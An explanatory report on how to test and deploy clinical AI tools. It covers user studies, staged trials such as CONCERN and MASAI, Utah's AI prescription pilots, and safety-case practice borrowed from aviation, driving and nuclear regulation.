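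Warnings have the least supporting evidence. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people told to ignore the AI's predictions were still influenced by them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on risk messages for health chatbots, in which participants read standard conversations and then rated their trust in the technology and their confidence about relying on it. These ratings are useful, but they don't show whether warnings help people spot bad answers, because a warning could lower trust in every answer equally.

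### Losing skills after regular use

A clinician who relies on an AI tool for months may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

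We cannot tell whether the software caused the whole drop, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received it. If it did, it led doctors to miss growths in about six of every 100 patients they examined without it. But other changes during the same period could have contributed. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Doctors using the AI in the second period found growths in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before it arrived. Since the software should help detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have changed too.

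Randomly assigning doctors to the staggered schedules that Wang and Baiocchi recommend would give stronger evidence. Until someone runs such a study, a hospital that depends on doctors to cope when the software fails has good reason to schedule some sessions without it and monitor the results.

### Whether the AI should decide alone

If AI alone beats doctors using AI, requiring a doctor to approve every output may make care worse. Medical AI researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in the *New York Times* in 2025 that doctors and AI should often divide the work instead of doing the same task together. The CORA figures make this division appealing, because CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions and the doctors' final answers in 608. The doctors avoided 31 of CORA's errors but were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67 cases, they had started with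 a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one.

The same counts also support keeping doctors involved. Either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right in 692 decisions (94%), so a doctor who always knew which to trust would have done much better than the AI alone, though nobody has shown how to get close to that figure. The counts also treat every error as equally harmful. The doctors' review would still have been worthwhile if each of CORA's 31 errors would have done more than about twice as much harm as each of the 67 errors the doctors made despite its advice.

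Critics of greater autonomy reply that these tests leave out the hardest part of a consultation, because whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts belong in it. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation in which users had to interview psychiatric patients, eight experts scored 37 percentage points higher than the best specialized medical model on objective measures, though the best language models scored higher than the experts on treatment and expressing empathy. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models from 2025 that reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing possible diagnoses along the way. Newer models may have narrowed both gaps.

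The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) makes a related distinction between diagnosis, where AI excels, and weighing treatments, which doctors still do better. The 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues doesn't fit this distinction well, since GPT-4 alone did about as well on treatment decisions as doctors using it.

Objections about rare failures and accountability are harder to answer with a higher average score. A test on a few hundred cases would probably miss an error that kills one patient in 10,000. When a doctor's decision harms a patient, the patient knows who made it, but an autonomous system needs someone who has agreed in advance to answer for its mistakes and can switch it off. Having a doctor approve the system's outputs doesn't provide real accountability if the doctor approves hundreds a day without time to check them.

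The answer will differ from task to task. Autonomous products already screen photographs of the retina, a task with a fixed input and a narrow question. A system advising someone who types "leg sore maybe pulled it" has to find out that the patient has just taken a long journey and uses hormonal contraception, both of which raise the risk of a blood clot.

The decisive evidence for any given task would be a comparison of clinicians alone, clinicians with the AI, and the AI alone on the same series of ordinary patients. If the AI would have to gather its own information in practice, it would have to do so in the study too. The researchers would count the errors that clinicians remove and add when they review the AI's output, weigh them by harm, and include enough patients to establish whether the worst failures are acceptably rare. Letting the AI work without review would be justified if review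 did more harm than good and the remaining risk was lower than that of the care patients would otherwise get. If review helped only with certain cases, the hospital could send those to a doctor and let the AI handle the rest.

### A checklist for judging a user study

A buyer can check five things before accepting a study as evidence that people use a product well:

1. **Real users.** The participants match the people named in the intended use. A chatbot for the public needs members of the public, with simulated patients only as a preliminary test.
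2. **Real interface.** Participants use the screen, citations and scores that the product will have, and type their own questions if its users will have to.
3. **Control group.** Other people do the same tasks with whatever they would use if the product did not exist, including a search engine.
4. **Wrong outputs included.** The study contains enough of the product's own errors to show how often users follow them, and reports those cases separately.
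5. **Current model version.** The study names the version it tested, and the developer can show that the one on sale has not changed in a way that could alter users' decisions.

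## Trying the system on real patients in stages

Once nurses have done well with a sepsis alert on prepared cases, a hospital can try it on real patients. It should do this in stages, and decide before each stage what result would justify moving to the next.

| Stage | What happens | What the hospital must know before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The alert runs on live records, and staff treating patients see nothing | Whether scores arrive in time, and how many alarms each shift would get |
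| Supervised pilot | One or two wards use the alert, and someone follows up every alarm | Whether nurses use it as intended, and whether it has harmed anyone |
| Controlled trial | Some wards get the alert and comparable wards do not | Whether patients are better off |
| Wider release | More wards and hospitals join in groups | Whether the benefit survives with fewer staff or different patients |

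If the pilot leads the hospital to change the threshold, the new threshold needs its own silent trial.

### Silent trials and first pilots

Silent trials can take longer than managers expect. If a hospital's wards admit 400 patients a month and 7% develop sepsis, the hospital will see 28 cases a month and need nearly four months to collect 100. It also has to decide who may look at the hidden scores. A researcher who sees a patient's risk reach 90% will find it hard not to tell the clinicians, so it is better to review the scores a day or more later.

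DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of researchers, sets out what to report from the first small studies of an AI system in live care. Its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones include who the users were, which version of the system they had, how often they departed from its advice, how their behavior changed with experience, and what malfunctions and harms occurred. A pilot with 20 nurses can show that they dismiss the alarm without reading it, or that no doctor is free to respond at night, and either problem would ruin a larger trial. The pilot is too small to show that patients live longer.

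### Choosing whom to randomize

Randomizing individual patients gives the most information per patient. It works badly if the same nurse looks after patients with and without the tool, because a nurse who has had a month of alarms may start checking everyone's breathing more often. Park and colleagues warn of this risk, called contamination, in trials where staff know which patients have the tool. Suppose an alert cuts the share of sepsis cases that nurses miss from 20% to 10%, but control patients get a third of that improvement because the same nurses treat them. The trial then measures a benefit of about 7 percentage points instead of 10, and needs more than twice as many patients to detect it.

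Randomizing clinicians prevents one person from treating both groups, although colleagues still talk to each other. Randomizing whole wards separates the groups better but reduces statistical power, because patients on a ward share staff and routines. If ρ is 0.01, 800 patients on one ward provide about as much information as 89 independent patients, by the formula for clustered cases given earlier.

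In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and the wards switch to it in random order. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of this kind in five Saudi hospitals, where wards switched from hidden to visible sepsis alerts in nine groups. Those alerts followed a simple rule, but the design suits AI equally well. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned stepped-wedge trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. Staff may accept this design more readily because every ward eventually gets the tool. The drawback is that most patients on wards with the tool come late in the trial, so a mild flu season at the end could look like a benefit of the tool unless the analysis allows for it.

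### What to measure and when to stop

A trial that uses a process measure, such as the time from alarm to antibiotics, needs far fewer patients than one that counts deaths. But process measures can mislead, since an alert may speed up antibiotics by causing doctors to give them to many people who don't have sepsis. The safest plan is to choose a patient outcome as the main result and use process measures to explain it.

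Researchers also need a rule for stopping early, and preferably an independent committee to apply it. If they check the results five times against the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%, so interim checks should use stricter limits. They need a separate rule for software malfunctions. If an alert attaches one patient's results to another's record, the hospital should switch the alert off immediately, even without evidence that anyone has died.

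In 2020, SPIRIT-AI added 15 items to the general guidelines for the protocol researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI added 14 to those for the report they write afterwards. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the version of the algorithm, how they handled missing or poor-quality data, how the output contributed to decisions, and what they found when they analyzed the system's errors. In 2022, Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 randomized trials of machine learning in healthcare and found that none met every CONSORT-AI standard.

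### Two trials of ward alerts

The CONCERN early warning system looks for signs that nurses are worried. A nurse who checks a patient's blood pressure every two hours, when the ward's policy requires it every six, has probably noticed something worrying. The software turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see, and updates it every hour. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system for a year at each of two health systems, randomizing 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024).

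| First event during the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |

A hazard ratio of 0.644 means that, at any given time, patients in the CONCERN group were dying at about 64% of the rate of the other patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% in the CONCERN group and 0.95% in the other group, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. CONCERN patients also went home about 15 hours sooner on average. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups.

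This is unusually strong evidence for a ward alert, but the table includes only deaths that came before any other recorded event. If a patient moved to intensive care and died there, the researchers counted only the move. The hazard ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected with CONCERN and 100 more moves to intensive care. If a quarter of those extra patients later died, the real reduction would be about 75 deaths. The researchers' explanation that earlier moves gave doctors time to treat people is plausible, and comparing all deaths in hospital would test it.

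The researchers also left out patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of these events. If a red icon prompted more conversations about such orders, some deaths in the CONCERN group would not have been counted. Because patients moved between units, they assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient deteriorated unnoticed in a control unit and then died in a CONCERN unit, the death could therefore count against the tool.

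The team had planned to update the model every three months, because nurses might record things differently once software was analyzing their notes. Rossetti (2024), in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, explains that an interim check found no need for updates. Both health systems therefore used one version throughout, which makes the result easier to interpret. The supplement is weaker on safety. It marks stopping guidelines as not applicable and defines a performance error as a failure to produce a score on time, so a green icon beside a dying patient would not count as an error.

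In an earlier trial, a different alert that had passed its software tests made no detectable difference to how many patients moved to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, the algorithm flagged 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The hospital's rapid response team received the alerts for one group but not the other. In the first group, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the second. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Perhaps the ward staff already knew which patients were in trouble, or the response team had little to add. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* suggests that success may depend more on the whole chain from data to treatment than on the algorithm's accuracy.

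### Breast screening with fewer readings

The MASAI trial used AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main results for 105,934 individually randomized women.

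The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The trial tested whether the AI group's rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's (non-inferiority). The ratio's 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, with the upper end just below the 1.20 limit.

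The trial did not prove the 12% reduction that AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports as fact, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 18%. The trial would have needed about five times as many women for a reduction of that size to be statistically significant. But non-inferiority is enough to make the system attractive, because it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8% without it) with no increase in false alarms.

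We still don't know whether fewer women will die. Some of the extra cancers that screening found might never have caused harm, and the result may not hold in countries where one radiologist reads each image.

### Language models in clinics

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of a language model that reads the record during a visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

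The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The reviewers judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce apparent errors more than it improves care. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

Clinicians left many serious warnings unresolved until Penda began coaching them, so a hospital that buys only the software may not get the same benefit. Clinicians with the tool triggered fewer serious warnings over time, probably because they were learning from it. If they had later switched to the control group, they would have kept some of the benefit.

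One of the larger randomized trials of a generative system published in 2026 tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report before they see a specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centers in China. Patients who used PreA on their own had consultations about 29% shorter than those who did not use it, and both patients and doctors rated the visits more highly. Shorter visits help a crowded clinic, but a three-minute consultation could miss something that a four-minute one would catch, so a hospital would want a follow-up study that counted missed diagnoses.

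### Loosening oversight in Utah

Utah can suspend some state rules for a company for a limited time, and it has used this power to let AI handle prescriptions. In the Nolla Health pilot, which started in October 2026, an AI system chooses creams and other topical treatments for adults whose acne is not severe. It can select only from approved options. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI makes them, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

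By the 3/n rule, if none of 100 patients gets a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With none in 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%, or 60 of every 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable if the harm is a week of sore skin. But if one of the treatments is unsafe in pregnancy and 20 of the 500 patients are pregnant, the error rate among pregnant patients could still be as high as about 15%, even if none of the 20 gets a harmful prescription.

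Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's earlier recommendations (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). If the rate were 96%, the chance of 100 prescriptions in a row without a disagreement would be under 2%. The state therefore has to distinguish harmful errors from differences of opinion before it can decide whether a stage went well. No results from the Nolla pilot appear to be public yet.

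In an older pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of data. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing 720. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on the other 65. After a second physician's review, about 22 remained in doubt. The system declined to renew the other 280, and physicians thought it had been too cautious with about 87 of them.

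The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, so they may have sometimes agreed because they relied on it too much. A better test would have independent physicians decide a random share of requests without seeing the AI's answer. Doctronic's co-founder says the company can tune the system to approve more requests, but the tuned version would need new evidence.

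About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents. It also reported that an outside team had found ways to attack the system and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The case for the pilot is that people stop taking medicines when renewals are slow or expensive. Utah could test whether the service helps by offering it to a random half of applicants and comparing how many in each group pick up their drugs over the next six months.

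In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had begun, called for its immediate suspension. The state replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that a system's agreement with physicians does not by itself show that it is safe to use alone. The College wants independent studies to look for missed problems and for worse results among underserved patients. The state has since removed one drug from Doctronic's list and set up an advisory group, and it was considering about 40 new proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides.

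A third company, Legion, has pass marks for renewing psychiatric drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and then 99% of the next 1,000. Pass marks are better than moving on after a fixed number of patients, but a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first test. They may also encourage reviewers to be lenient. The state says physicians agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other, and if that is around 91%, an honest reviewer would struggle to agree with any system 98% of the time.

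The pilots have also raised legal questions. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient. Nolla's later contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. But a state cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review.

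### Whether every tool needs a randomized trial

The best argument for requiring randomized trials is that promising tools often fail to help. The Barnes-Jewish algorithm had passed validation. Without a control group, its users could have pointed to patients the team saved after an alert, and nobody would have known that similar patients did as well without an alert.

The main argument against testing in stages is that it takes years. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main result nearly five years later. The CONCERN trial ended in October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. If the tool prevents one death per 250 patients, waiting those two and a half years led to about 250 preventable deaths at a hospital with 25,000 eligible admissions a year.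 Language models change even faster, and companies have already replaced the model used in the Penda study several times.

An invented example shows how to weigh the two risks. A hospital thinks a new alert has a 30% chance of saving 100 lives a year, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of causing 100 deaths a year. If it installs the alert everywhere for five years, it can expect to save 20 lives a year, or 100 in total. If it instead tries the alert in a random half of its wards for the first year, it can expect to save 10 lives that year. Assuming the trial correctly shows whether the alert works, the hospital then uses it everywhere only if it does, saving an expected 0.3 × 100 × 4 = 120 lives over the remaining four years. Starting with a trial therefore saves an expected 130 lives, compared with 100 for installing the alert everywhere at once.

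The advantage disappears if the hospital will replace the alert after two years, because both plans will have saved 40 lives by then. Testing this way is therefore hardest to justify for short-lived products, unless the trial's result also applies to their successors. Developers could help by keeping the screen and the response procedure the same when they update a model, and by repeating the tests with users.

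Few hospitals can install a tool on every ward in the same week, so randomizing the order often adds little delay. Where randomizing is impossible, a comparison with similar wards is better than nothing. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how researchers in Canada evaluated CHARTwatch, an alert for patient deterioration, by comparing changes over time across 13,649 general medicine admissions with changes across 8,470 admissions to units without the alert. For example, if deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.5% on wards with an alert and from 2.0% to 1.8% on the others, the estimated effect of the alert is a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. This estimate can be wrong if death rates on the two kinds of ward were already following different trends.

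Requiring a trial for every AI tool would waste effort on tools such as a program that sorts a clinic's mail, and on minor updates to a product that has already had a good trial. The case for requiring one is much stronger when a mistake could kill and the tool changes who gets treatment or removes a clinician's check. A hospital that says a trial of such a tool would take too long should have to explain why it can't randomize the order of its own rollout.

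## Assembling a safety case, as aviation, driving and nuclear power do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. By the end of its trials, a hospital has results from work such as a validation study, a test with nurses, a silent trial and perhaps a comparison of wards, and the safety case must explain why these results together justify switching the tool on. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their development to disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

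*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the protocol for a study of AI in emergency calls, contrasts safety cases with a compliance-based approach, in which people assume that a technology is safe if it meets specified standards. Making a safety case is more demanding, because its author usually has to show that they have understood and dealt with all the relevant risks.

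### A short safety case for a ward alarm

A safety case starts with a top claim. For the invented sepsis alert, it might read:

> Care on this hospital's adult medical and surgical wards is at least as safe with the sepsis alert as it was without it.

The author then defines the terms. "The sepsis alert" means one version of the software with a threshold of 30%. The definition of "these wards" includes operating limits, such as a maximum number of patients per nurse and blood results that arrive within an hour. "As safe" means that nurses recognize at least as many sepsis cases in time. Next, the author lists the hazards, each with a testable sub-claim.

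| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low score reassures nurses as a patient deteriorates | Nurses recognize at least 40% of the cases the alert misses | Test with nurses on prepared cases | Nurses may rely on the alert more after a year |
| False alarms teach nurses to ignore correct ones | Nurses act in time on 90% of correct alarms | Pilot on two wards | The pilot wards had extra staff |
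| A missing blood result lowers the score | The software withholds the score | Stress tests and silent trial | The laboratory may change its codes |
| The score appears in the wrong patient's record | An identity check blocks it | No mismatch in 30,000 independent checks | The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000 |

The 40% in the first row assumes that the wards have 400 sepsis cases a year and that nurses without the alert recognize 280 of them in time. The alert catches 60% of cases, or 240, and nurses act in time on 90% of those, or 216. To match the old total, they must also recognize 64 of the 160 cases that the alert misses, which is 40%. If the test with nurses shows that they recognize 55% of the missed cases, with a confidence interval from 45% to 65%, the wards can expect to recognize about 304 cases in total, or 288 at the lower end of the interval.

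The 55% supports the sub-claim only if the prepared cases resemble the ones the alert misses on the wards, and if nurses on a night shift behave as they did in the test. The author has to state and defend both assumptions. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published example safety case for an AI model because it cited evidence for the claim that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

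Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument, because mixing them makes readers lose track of the main risks. The risk argument covers the hazards themselves. Confidence arguments explain why the evidence is reliable, for example because qualified people compiled the list of hazards. Operational arguments cover conditions that must hold once the system is in use, such as staff training.

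Hawkins also wants safety case authors to challenge their own argument at every level. In his example of an insulin pump, the author first lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards, then adds allergic reactions because some patients were allergic to the materials in earlier pumps. Another objection is that patients might modify the pump, which the author rebuts with tests of its tamper-proof casing. People may also not follow the user's guide. To address this, the author needs an operational argument based on training records and audits, some of which will not exist until the pump is in use.

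Because nurses may come to rely more on the sepsis alert, the hospital should monitor how often they recognize the cases the alert misses. It could commit to suspending the alert if they recognize fewer than 40% of those cases. With about 13 such cases a month, the hospital would need roughly half a year of data to measure the rate to within 11 percentage points, and it should state this in the safety case.

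### The York method for the learned part

A safety case for a whole ward needs a more detailed safety case for the model inside the software. The usual method is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument.

| Stage | What the developer of the sepsis alert would do |
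|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out how a wrong score could contribute to each hazard on the ward |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn "warn nurses in time" into measurable targets for sensitivity and false alarms |
| 3. Data management | Show that the records represent the intended patients |
| 4. Model learning | Explain how the model was chosen and trained |
| 5. Verification | Test the finished model on separate data against every requirement |
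| 6. Deployment | Connect it to live records and test it there |

The second stage is often the hardest, because it translates a need on the road or ward into requirements a model can be tested against. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must see pedestrians near a crossing from 50 meters away. One requirement is that the box the software draws around a person be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. For cancer screening, the requirements would include true and false positive rates that take into account how well human experts do and how closely someone checks the output.

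The method covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes the safety requirements passed down from the wider system are correct, so a perfect AMLAS case for a badly specified alert would still leave patients at risk. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider human oversight, including automation bias, when they set requirements for the model. If a developer accepts a less accurate model because nurses will catch its errors, the case for the model depends on the test with nurses. The guidance also focuses on models trained once, on labeled examples, and fits a chatbot less well.

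### The NHS standards

The NHS in England already expects safety cases for health software, whether or not the software uses AI. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organizations that deploy their products. Under both standards, a clinician trained in digital safety, called the clinical safety officer, oversees a hazard log and a safety case report. Unlike ISO 14971, DCB0129 deals only with risks to patients, as the NHS explains in *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. A developer can reuse one case for every customer, but each hospital has to write one for its own setting.

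The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 would let NHS England make future versions binding on hospitals and their suppliers.

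Many hospitals do not follow existing safety standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations and received 204 replies. Only 17% of the digital tools with reported data had both safety cases, and 70% had neither. A missing safety case does not prove that a tool is unsafe, and most of these tools were probably not AI. But no central body checks compliance, and mistakes in ordinary software can affect many people. After an error in QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, clinicians had to review patients who had been wrongly scored over seven years.

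### Aviation: more evidence for worse failures

Aircraft designers first assess what would happen if a function failed, then use that assessment to set the design assurance level of its software. The frequencies below are the usual targets for large airliners and cover failures of the function from any cause.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Target for average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Under 1 per billion flight hours |
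| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Under 1 per 10 million |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Under 1 per 100,000 |
| D | Minor | Under 1 per 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Nobody can show a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing alone. By the 3/n rule, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft. Engineers rely instead on backup systems and a disciplined design process. For conventional software, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and check that all the code traces back to a requirement.

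Learned software breaks this chain. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can check the code that multiplies and adds the weights but cannot trace any one weight to a requirement such as "detect the runway". It is also hard to list the ways the network could fail, because engineers may not be able to identify its odd behavior in advance.

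The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for AI that stays fixed in use, which it calls learned AI, but says that engineers need new methods to show compliance. It is developing these methods with companies project by project, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Learning AI, which keeps changing during flight, is still a research topic. Hospitals could use the same distinction, since testing a sepsis score gives little evidence about a version that retrains itself every night.

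Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is further along in writing general rules. Its paper for a September 2026 conference describes four levels of AI (EASA, 2026). The hospital examples are rough equivalents.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information with no link to a decision | Software that sorts old records for an archive |
| 1 | Assists a person | A sepsis score |
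| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A renewal system whose decisions a doctor monitors |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy |

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal to apply them to each area of aviation was due in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that adds Level 3, with comments due by August. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are writing ED-324, the industry standard on machine learning. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December.

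EASA describes Level 2 AI as cooperating and collaborating with people. The FAA avoids such language and says that "AI cannot be a copilot", because a pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, and because people may become unsure who is responsible. The FAA's wording seems safer for hospitals too. The Ohio State nurses needed to know when a prediction was wrong, and calling the software a teammate would not have given them that information.

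Under EASA's position on software tools, a tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on them without such checks. California's exemption for AI messages that a professional has reviewed resembles the first part of this rule, but it has no matching requirement for approval when people rely on outputs without full, independent verification.

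### Driving: hazards without a fault

A car can hurt someone even when every part works as designed, for example if its camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 is the international standard for such hazards. Under it, engineers look for conditions that trigger them, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) combines this process with AMLAS in a safety case for automatic braking, with 34 items of evidence for the learned component. Medicine has the same kind of hazard. The Epic sepsis score was working as designed when it missed about two-thirds of cases in patients under 34, because young patients rarely reach its threshold.

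UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It lists topics the developer must address, requires independent assessment, and calls for measures that would reveal after release that a claim in the safety case was wrong. It does not set a pass mark or a number of test miles, so developers have to justify their own.

Approval rules for automated vehicles vary widely. The United States has no general requirement for federal approval before sale. Companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and states decide where driverless cars may operate. The EU has had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but the government does not expect the full system to start until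 2027. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a global regulation that would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reports after approval.

Waymo has the longest public record of driverless service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. The company chose the comparison, but that alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for so large a difference.

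It takes far fewer miles of driving to show a reduction in common harms than a reduction in deaths. Suppose comparable human drivers have one injury crash every 300,000 miles and one death every 80 million, which is roughly the recent US average for deaths. Over 270 million miles, they would have 900 injury crashes. A fleet with 82% fewer would have about 162, and allowing for chance, the reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. The human drivers would have only about 3.4 deaths, and a fleet no safer than them would still have a 15% chance of one death or none. If the true reduction in deaths were 20%, a company would need about 14 billion miles, or about 50 times Waymo's total, for a good chance of proving it.

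The total also mixes software versions and kinds of road. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, from Carscoops, reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet. These events don't contradict the 82%, but a good average over millions of city miles is weak evidence about a rare situation on a freeway. A safety case therefore lists hazards one by one and states operating limits that the company can tighten.

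### Nuclear power: testing the crew with the control room

In September 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise plants to use existing safety engineering where they can, and to grade AI by its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. No established method exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail, so the wider system should keep the plant safe when one does. A plant could, for example, let AI suggest a setting while a simple conventional device blocks any value outside safe limits.

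In the UK, a nuclear plant's operator must write a safety case and show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not the plant uses AI. US operators have long been able to make changes without prior approval if the changes have little effect on safety, so they may be able to adopt AI that searches documents or schedules maintenance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US regulator to overhaul its rules within 18 months, so operators should check the current text. Neither country's regulator appears to have approved a machine-learning system to control a reactor's safety functions.

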